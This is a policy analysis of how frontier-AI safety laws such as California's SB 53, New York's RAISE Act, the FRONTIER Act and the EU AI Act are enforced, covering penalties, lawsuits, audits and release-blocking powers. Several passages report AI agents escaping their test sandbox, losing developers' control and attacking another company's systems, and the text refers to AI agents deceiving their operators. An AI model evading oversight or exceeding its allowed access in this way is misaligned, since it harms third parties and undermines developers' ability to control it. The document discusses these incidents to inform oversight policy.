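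Under New York's RAISE Act, the maximum penalty will rise to $3 million after a first violation, but it's unclear whether a second breach counts as a later violation if nobody has sued over the first. A company that uses one protocol in both states could owe penalties to both for the same breach. New York's attorney general can also use a much older, general power to seek court orders against businesses that repeatedly break the law.

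### How much does the fine deter?

A simple way to estimate the deterrent effect of a fine is to calculate what a company should expect to pay:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance that the state wins × fine

Suppose there is a 20% chance that anyone notices a breach, and a 50% chance that the state wins the case. The expected penalty for one violation is then at most 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $100,000.

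A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes, and the expected penalty in about one minute. For a company at the law's $500 million threshold, the full $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. Neither company would change its plans for an important release because of these amounts.

The result depends heavily on what counts as one violation, which SB 53 doesn't define. Imagine a company whose protocol promises five safety tests before each release. In one year it releases three models without running any of the tests, and it sells each model for 100 days before it catches up. Skipping the tests lets it start selling earlier, which brings in an extra $10 million. With the same chances of detection and success, the possible penalties are:

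| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum fine in California | Expected penalty in California | Maximum fine in New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole failure to follow the protocol | 1 | $1 million | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Each release | 3 | $3 million | $300,000 | $7 million |
| Each missing test | 15 | $15 million | $1.5 million | $43 million |
| Each day that each model is on sale | 300 | $300 million | $30 million | $898 million |

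In California, the company gains $10 million by skipping the tests, and the expected penalty exceeds that gain only if the fine is more than $100 million. Fines reach that level only if each day counts as a separate violation. Daily fines are also badly matched to company size. A $300 million fine is a little over two days' revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, but 60% of a year's revenue for a company at the threshold.

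California's attorney general would have trouble defending a count that treats each day of a breach as a separate violation of SB 53. The company could point out that the legislature explicitly set that rule in the labeling law, and argue that it would have done the same in SB 53 if it had wanted to. Fortune wrote in February that penalties could reach millions of dollars depending on a violation's severity and duration. SB 53's penalty clause doesn't mention duration, though a judge could treat a longer breach as more severe.

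Counting each release separately seems most natural in this example, because the company promised to run the tests before every release. Counting each missing test would make the fine larger, but it would also penalize companies for being specific. A competitor that promised only "appropriate testing" would have made one promise per release instead of five.

### Publicity, court orders and internal documents

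Supporters of SB 53 can reply that large companies worry less about the fine than about a lawsuit's other consequences, such as bad publicity, which doesn't depend on the state winning. If a lawsuit would cost the company in the example $100 million in lost business and legal fees, a 20% chance of being sued has an expected cost of $20 million, twice what the company gained by skipping the tests. A lawsuit is especially unwelcome when a company is trying to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was in November 2026, because investors will ask about it.

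Incident reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. So a company can report a serious incident without the public finding out, unless the state or someone else announces it.

A court order could do more than a fine by requiring the company to run the missing tests or stop using a model. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, so the attorney general would probably have to use another law to get such an order.

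Lawsuits also give the state access to internal documents. This may be the most valuable way they help enforce a protocol, since the company holds most of the evidence of whether it complied. The state can subpoena documents before it sues, but the company may resist, as OpenAI did when California investigated it.

### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents got out of control during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California says OpenAI has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state about the July attack, because the attack hadn't caused the kind of harm the law covers and the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

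The point about the test is debatable, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Even so, OpenAI could have argued that the attack didn't show the increase in catastrophic risk that the law requires.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation into OpenAI by early September (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). At the end of the month, his office announced that it had served the company with a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). At about the same time, Bonta told a business conference that his office was looking very closely at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and called this "a top priority" (Cheng, *California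 AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Fifteen state attorneys general also formally told OpenAI to preserve every record of the July attack (The Next Web, *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*).

On November 16, California sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or supervision, and that it misled its customers and the public about how careful its testing was. The complaint calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable."

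The complaint also alleges that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with a small amount of public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state says the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. If that is accurate, even an attorney general with a subpoena couldn't quickly find out what OpenAI had done, and the watchdogs who accused the company of breaking its protocol had far less information.

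OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company takes misalignment seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Other developers have had similar incidents, but that is a weak defense against a claim of deception. If OpenAI told people it had a problem under control when it didn't, the statement was false whether or not its competitors had the same problem.

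The complaint's caption cites two laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs cite SB 53, but in those paragraphs the state accuses OpenAI of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies," which is very close to SB 53's wording about a company that fails to comply with its own framework.

The caption doesn't show whether the state also relies on SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so a plaintiff can use it to sue over violations of other statutes. The state could present a breach of SB 53 as one of OpenAI's unlawful practices without citing SB 53 on the first page. But a company's internal policies may include many rules that aren't in its published protocol, and breaking those wouldn't violate SB 53.

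### How a safety statement becomes evidence of deception

The Unfair Competition Law also prohibits "fraudulent" practices, a term that is broader here than in ordinary fraud cases. The attorney general only has to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public, not that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state has to show that the monitoring and the environments were much worse than these assurances suggested. Its case gets some support from OpenAI's statement that it did not learn it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

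This kind of claim reduces the advantage of writing a vague protocol. Even if nobody can prove that a company broke a promise of "robust monitoring," the phrase may lead readers to believe that the company would notice if its models attacked somebody. OpenAI could call such phrases "puffery," the legal term for boasts too vague for any reasonable person to rely on, but that defense would be awkward for a company that wants governments to trust its safety work.

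OpenAI might also argue that its statements are part of the public debate about AI and deserve full First Amendment protection. Nike made a similar argument when an activist sued it over its statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) and treated the statements as commercial speech, which gets less protection.

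The general law has other advantages for a prosecutor over SB 53's own ban on misleading statements. It has no good-faith exception, and it isn't limited to statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with a protocol.

The fines can be larger too, even though the maximum is only $2,500 per violation. It takes 400 violations to match SB 53's maximum for a single violation, but courts can count violations generously when a company has misled many people. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for the misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The courts counted individual brochures and other communications as violations, at $1,250 each.

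A state can bring such a case without a law like SB 53. Florida has none, but it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 under its general law against deceptive business practices. The suit also claims negligence and public nuisance, and it seeks damages, court orders and up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). It concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users rather than catastrophic risk, but the Florida Attorney General likewise accuses OpenAI of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings.

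SB 53 adds evidence to these cases, because the protocols and model reports it requires contain statements that an attorney general can later compare with what the company did.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is, roughly, something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of many people. A court can order whoever is responsible to end it, even if they made no misleading statement and broke no promise. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld an order that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from old houses.

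This claim comes closest, of those in the OpenAI case, to the minimum safety standard that California gave up when it passed SB 53 instead of SB 1047. The court would have to decide whether OpenAI's testing was unreasonably dangerous, and OpenAI's protocol wouldn't determine the answer.

It is also the riskier claim. Cheng wrote that the July attack did no serious damage, so much of the state's argument concerns harm that might happen later. According to Barmann, NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) described the state's fear that AI agents would interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks. A judge may find those dangers too speculative. Some courts have also refused to extend nuisance law to dangerous products. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers because it thought the trial court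 had stretched nuisance law too far.

### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

Also in November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law, seeking a court order rather than money. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They argue in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* that none of the companies has a realistic plan to prevent its technology from causing further harm.

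Bonta treats OpenAI's reassurances as evidence that it misled people, whereas the nonprofits treat the companies' warnings as evidence that they know how dangerous their products are. Their complaint cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

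These two lawsuits put a company's lawyers in a difficult position. If the company plays down the risks, the state may accuse it of deception, and if it describes them frankly, someone may cite its statements as evidence that it knew about them. The safest course is to say as little as possible, but SB 53 makes that harder for large developers.

The nonprofits first have to show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if the practice they challenge caused them to lose money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court ruled that an organization can meet this requirement by spending staff time responding to a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it didn't spend that time preparing the lawsuit. Groups that already worked on AI safety or on protecting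 children online may well qualify.

If they do, outsiders might have a way to enforce SB 53 as well. Only the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalty, but the act doesn't mention private suits that seek a court order under other laws. A nonprofit could argue that breaking a safety protocol is an unlawful business practice and ask a judge to make the company follow the protocol. The company would answer that the legislature meant to leave enforcement entirely to the attorney general. California's main privacy act explicitly bars anyone from using it as the basis for a private suit under another law, but SB 53's penalty clause has no such provision.

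Bonta's case still looks stronger than the nonprofits' suit because it concerns one company, particular statements and incidents that have already happened. A judge may think the legislature should decide whether the whole industry is developing AI too dangerously.

### Why did the state lead with older laws?

A critic of SB 53 could take Bonta's choice of laws as a sign that SB 53 is weak. OpenAI had experienced one of the most serious known failures to control AI models, yet the state put two much older laws on the front page of its complaint. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's legal protocol contained no promise that the incidents clearly broke. Its central promise is about *deploying* a model, but the incidents happened during testing, and the rest of the protocol is worded so vaguely that a breach would be hard to prove.

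OpenAI seems to agree that SB 53 needs strengthening. It originally opposed the law, but in August it asked California to toughen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

However, an attorney general has other good reasons to prefer the older laws, the simplest being that they offer stronger remedies. A successful nuisance or unfair competition claim can lead to an order that changes how OpenAI tests its models, but under SB 53 the state could win on every point and collect only a few million dollars. Bonta would have had reason to choose the older laws even if OpenAI had clearly broken its protocol. This explanation may be the most persuasive, but it isn't much of a defense of SB 53, because it means the penalty for breaking a protocol is too small to justify a major case.

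Courts have also interpreted the older laws for decades, while nobody has tested SB 53 in court. If Bonta relied on SB 53, OpenAI might argue that it violates the First Amendment, and a loss could weaken the law in every later case. General consumer law is also a less obvious target for a federal government that wants to limit state laws on AI.

Bonta might also be able to act against OpenAI directly under an agreement separate from SB 53. When he allowed the company to restructure in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks, which was relaying a report by POLITICO. If OpenAI broke those commitments, Bonta might be able to enforce the agreement. The state had to accept the commitments before they took effect, but SB 53 doesn't give it that power over a company's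 protocol.

The state may also not yet know whether OpenAI broke its protocol. To prove that a company skipped a required risk assessment, for example, the attorney general needs records of the assessments it did carry out, and Bonta says OpenAI has withheld much of what he asked for. He could rely on the July attack and OpenAI's public statements without waiting for the records. If the court orders OpenAI to hand them over, he may find grounds for a claim under SB 53 too.

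## Adding outside review: audits, regulators and the power to block a release

California's attorney general asked for OpenAI's internal records only after the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and by his account he received very little. Outside review would let somebody see such records before anything went wrong. It could also fill a larger gap in SB 53, under which nobody can tell a company its protocol is too weak. A legislature can simply require audits of whether companies keep their promises, or it can go much further and let a public body stop a release.

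### Checking whether a company kept its promises

In a compliance audit, an outsider compares a company's protocol with its records. Illinois will require one every year from 2028. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, a Michigan bill would also make audits mandatory but isn't close to passing, and a Massachusetts bill would only make companies disclose whether they use outside evaluators.

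The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, would require a large developer to hire an auditor each year and provide the records, staff and unredacted documents the auditor reasonably needs. The company could insist that auditors read sensitive material on its premises. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the findings. The auditor would report whether the company had "substantially complied" with its protocol and describe any material deviations. The company would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

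An auditor with this access could have quickly settled part of the dispute over GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI's records should show whether it assessed the risk of losing control of the model. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would have been harder to settle, because it was about what a table in OpenAI's protocol meant, and the bill doesn't specify whether an auditor should accept the company's reading. In both cases, a yearly audit might have come months after the release.

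A company with a weak protocol could get a clean report every year and then advertise it. It would also still choose and pay its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment on this arrangement in pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

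An American law could copy Gujarat by having a public office assign the auditors. This would help less than it did there, because there are only a few large AI developers. An auditor who offends one of them may lose a big share of the available work, whoever makes the assignments. Many people with the right skills have also worked for one of these companies or would like to.

California has started to regulate AI auditors but does not yet require anyone to hire them. Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI audits on September 9, 2026. OpenAI endorsed both that month, according to Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations that assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered people from conducting the audits it covers after that date, according to Xinhua's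 *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Neither audit law seems to require AI developers to be audited, since the governor's office presented mandatory outside oversight as a new proposal two months later. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. Illinois's audit requirement begins a year before California's registry is due, so the first auditors of frontier AI companies may start work before any state has decided who is qualified.

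### Checking whether the protocol is good enough

The FRONTIER Act would go further for the biggest companies, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. Each would have to retain an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Department of Commerce. The organization would report at least once every six months on whether the company's protocol and practices reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and would recommend corrections. The report would go to the government and the company at the same time.

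Outside review would make vague wording much less useful to a company. An assessor who read that OpenAI applies "appropriate" safeguards could ask which ones and report that the answer wasn't good enough.

The assessor needs a standard, however, and the one in the bill is surprisingly lenient. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 3% chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people. If the assessor values a life at $13 million, which is close to the figure that federal agencies use, the expected loss is

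0.03 × 100,000 × $13 million = $39 billion

The benefits are larger, so the model passes.

Now suppose that a $100 million filter would reduce the chance of the attack from 3% to 1%, lowering the expected loss by $26 billion. In a negligence case, a court would typically ask whether a further precaution was worth its cost, and this one plainly is. But the bill's definition compares only the totals, and the model passes with or without the filter. The test also becomes easier to pass as a model becomes more valuable, which would help the most capable models. Assessors could choose to be stricter, and the Department of Commerce could tell them to be, but the definition gives a company a good argument against both.

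The bill would require each license applicant to propose its own tests and explain how it will keep them current, so licensing wouldn't give assessors better tests than the companies have.

Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, sees this as a strength. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and moves too fast for fixed rules, so the government should license competing assessors and hold them accountable for results. FAI, another supporter of the bill, adds that this approach draws on industry specialists' expertise.

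Competition can also make assessors more lenient. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by having the Department of Commerce revoke an assessor's license if models it verified turn out not to be acceptably safe. An assessor could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, which the company failed to make. This gives assessors a good reason to write down their doubts. The threat of losing a license is weaker for risks such as biological attacks, though, because a lenient assessor could work for many years before events exposed a mistake.

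ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should conduct assessments at first, because no private market for them exists yet. The government could later hand the work to approved private firms while keeping the authority to act itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also argues that, with roughly five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster than building a private assessment industry, and more independent.

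This is the stronger position for now because five companies are too few customers for a market to offer much competition. The government would need more money, however. In June 2026, lawmakers proposed raising the annual budget of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, from $15 million to $100 million, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). They also proposed letting CAISI pay technical experts more than the usual government salaries.

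### The European Union's AI Office

The European Union also lets companies write their own protocols, but it has a regulator that can judge those protocols. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks." A Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Its steps include writing a safety framework, following it and reporting on each model.

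Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

The European rules cover more models than California's. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can designate smaller models too. As CSIS notes, the European rules also cover more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

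A company that signed the code sends the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of completing it. It also sends a report on each new model, normally by the time of release. It can release the model without waiting for the Office to reply or give approval.

What the Office can do afterward has no equivalent in California. The duties on developers began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on August 2, 2026. It can now:

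- demand documents and information
- test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary
- require a company to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if testing has raised serious concerns
- restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have the company withdraw or recall it

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that takes in $50 billion a year could owe $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

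OpenAI uses the same Frontier Governance Framework in California and the EU, and it has no risk tiers for harmful manipulation. California's attorney general would have no reason to object, because SB 53 doesn't cover that risk. But the European code calls for those tiers, so the AI Office could ask OpenAI to add them. If OpenAI refused, the Office could investigate whether the company was still meeting its duties under the AI Act.

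The European approach probably deals with the most serious weakness of SB 53 without slowing releases much, since companies can release models without waiting. They can also still choose their own methods. But under the code, a company still proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Office can dispute those criteria, but in OpenAI's case it would have to challenge a "holistic judgment" instead of enforcing a number.

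Such arguments take time because the Office may have to request and read documents, test the model and talk to the company before it orders anything. By then, the company may have replaced the model. The Office also needs staff who know enough to challenge the company's specialists. Because the process depends on confidential documents, outsiders may not find out that the Office has asked a company to change its framework, or why the Office was satisfied.

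Europe hasn't fully solved the problem of finding outside evaluators either. The AI Act doesn't require companies to use them. The code does, but with exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when a company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable, but it makes companies more likely to be exempt where evaluators are scarce.

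### Standards set by the government

A European regulator still starts from a document the company wrote. Many American advocates want the government to write the main requirements instead. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and nineteen other organizations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders asking them to let the government, "not AI companies," set binding safety standards. The individuals who also signed included Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

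The signatories based their case largely on the events of that summer, when AI models escaped human oversight and attacked other companies' systems, and whistleblowers came forward. They argued that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell what unreleased models could do, or whether companies were following even their own commitments. They wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow," so they wanted independent audits to be mandatory as well.

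Standards would let those auditors check a company against something other than its own protocol. ARI argues in its proposal that "there are no standards" if companies define safety on their own terms.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a plan in October that would give the job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government and outside groups would then test models continuously. An aide suggested dividing the testing by subject. Government experts would test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, because that takes national security expertise, and outside groups might test whether AI agents deceive their operators, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

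California may be the first to require outside review. In September, Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. The resulting recommendations, published on November 18, would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reported that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

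The main drawback of government standards is that they take a long time to write. NIST took about eighteen months to produce its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, and it contains no numerical safety limits. Binding limits would be more controversial, and a company could challenge them in court.

One way to reduce this problem is to begin with precautions that experts already understand. A regulator could require strong security against theft, a working way to shut a model down and a written record of every safety test long before it could decide how much help with biology a model should be allowed to give. It could make these precautions mandatory while letting companies choose how to carry them out.

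The FRONTIER Act takes a cautious step in this direction. The Department of Commerce would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for companies' protocols, and would review them every year. The department might, for example, require a protocol to name the tests behind each risk threshold.

However, the draft's section on protocols lists what a company must include without mentioning the department's minimum requirements, and its fines apply only to violations of that section. A company whose protocol falls short of those requirements might therefore argue that it owes no fine. The sponsors clearly intend the requirements to bind, since the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes protocols as "conforming to" them, and adding one sentence to the draft would fix the gap.

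The bill also lets the department raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, those models could fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend it to cover them.

### Stopping a release

A government can stop a dangerous model by requiring a public body's approval before every release, or by letting companies release models and stepping in when it sees a serious danger.

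Prior approval matters most for models whose weights a company publishes. Once people have copied the weights, nobody can recall them, so an order to withdraw the model comes too late. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, although that doesn't undo any harm already done.

How long prior approval delays a release depends on how many evaluators the government has. Suppose five companies each release four frontier models a year, and a team needs six weeks to examine one. That is 120 weeks of work a year, which three teams could handle if the releases were evenly spaced. But companies tend to release models in response to each other's launches. If all five wanted to release a model in the same month, two would have to wait for a free team, and a company that waited might lose much of its advantage over competitors for reasons unrelated to safety.

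OpenAI's blueprint for federal law proposes something between testing and approval. CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but couldn't block it. If CAISI missed a deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that this requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI has the staff to keep up. The deadline protects companies from a slow agency, but it also means Congress could quietly weaken the law by underfunding CAISI.

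OpenAI asked Congress for more in September, including mandatory alignment evaluations as "gates" before deployment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. How much this would add depends on who decides whether a model has failed. If the company decides, the requirement would be close to what OpenAI already promises in its own protocol.

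The FRONTIER Act uses emergency orders instead of prior approval. If the Secretary of Commerce found in writing that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could suspend its release, development or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. An assessor who discovered an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

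This would fill a gap that ARI identified in SB 53: the law gives nobody the power to respond to an emergency. But the government could use it only against a risk that is present or impending. If an assessor found that a company's safeguards were poor but saw no immediate danger, the secretary couldn't stop the release on those grounds.

Anthropic circulated a weaker draft bill among lawmakers, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The main difference between the two bills is that Anthropic's could leave a model available while the government argues its case, whereas the FRONTIER Act keeps it unavailable while the company argues. The FRONTIER Act's approach seems better, provided that the hearing is quick, because a mistaken order costs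 a company some weeks of sales, while a mistaken delay could lead to deaths.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. One reason may be that the proposal would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, according to a headline in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

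### The case against government discretion

Recent events provide a serious argument for that limit, even though it may seem to favor the companies. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then considered requiring government review of such models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of releasing them only "after they've been proven safe."

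The executive order that followed in June created only a voluntary process for companies to give the government early access to their models. CAISI also has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But on June 12, less than two weeks after the order, the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

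A critic could call this process opaque and arbitrary. A company that volunteers for a review has no legal standard to meet, so it can't know in advance what result will satisfy the government. If the results stay private, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers were careful or favored one company over another. The government may then set the process aside and use an unrelated power. Officials with that much freedom could use safety as a pretext to punish a company for its politics.

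This is the best argument against giving an agency a broad power to block releases, and it applies whichever party is in office. It is less persuasive as an argument for leaving standards to the companies, because a published standard also limits the officials who enforce it. A company can ask a judge whether it has met the standard. The same statute could therefore satisfy both the coalition that wrote to the Senate, which doesn't want companies to write their own rules, and critics of the White House, who object to officials inventing rules as they go along.

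The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come fairly close to this. Each order would have to state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. But "imminent catastrophic risk" is still a matter of judgment, and the government might still restrict a model on some other ground, such as export control.

### Which federal bills would override state laws?

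Members of Congress offered several competing plans in 2026. The first was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. They turned its core into the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. In September, three senators were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act.

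The table lists them roughly from the smallest departure from self-written protocols to the largest. The order of the last two is uncertain because neither plan had a published bill text when its terms became known.

| Proposal | What it adds | What happens to state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators, who need no license; a block if a court finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some |
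| Great American AI Act | Audits by licensed private organizations; fines of up to $1 million a day | Overrides laws on developing AI models for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Compliance audits; adequacy reviews of the largest companies; minimum requirements for protocols; emergency orders | Overrides laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Outside checks; civil penalties; emergency power to stop dangerous models | States can go further |
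| Senate draft | A duty of care; power to block releases, which companies can challenge in court | Overrides state AI laws |

The Senate draft would restore much of what California gave up with SB 1047. The senators hadn't agreed on how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

Four of the five plans would override state laws to some extent. Trahan's office called the laws in California, New York and Illinois "federalized" under the June draft, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the text does not distinguish this from ordinary preemption. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, objected that the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling. According to The Next Web, Anthropic told critics that the wording of its own override was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite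 it.

The FRONTIER Act's override of state law is narrower than the June draft's. It does not apply to general laws, so California could probably continue its nuisance and deception case against OpenAI. But the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as examples of the kind of statute it is meant to override.

California would gain more than it lost from that exchange. Companies would face audits and reviews that SB 53 doesn't require. They would have to report any loss of control over a model, and the theft of a model even if nobody was hurt. Each day of a violation would count as a separate violation, which would settle the dispute over how to count them under SB 53. The company in the earlier example that skipped fifteen safety tests could owe up to $300 million. State attorneys general could still sue, and could seek court orders as well as fines.

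States would lose some protection against false statements. The federal ban covers only a company's reports on its models, and only statements that the company *knows* are inaccurate, while SB 53 also covers careless claims and statements made elsewhere. The bigger loss would be the states' freedom to improve their laws. If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act in July, California probably couldn't adopt the mandatory outside testing that its governor's experts recommended in November. It's less clear whether California could still set baseline standards or order a shutdown, since the summary's list of forbidden subjects doesn't mention either.

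Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January will expire with the current session, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both houses in November, so Cantwell may become chair of the Senate Commerce Committee just as Becerra takes office in Sacramento. If California acts first, Congress will have to decide whether to override a law under which the government sets the standards, rather than one that mostly leaves them to the companies.
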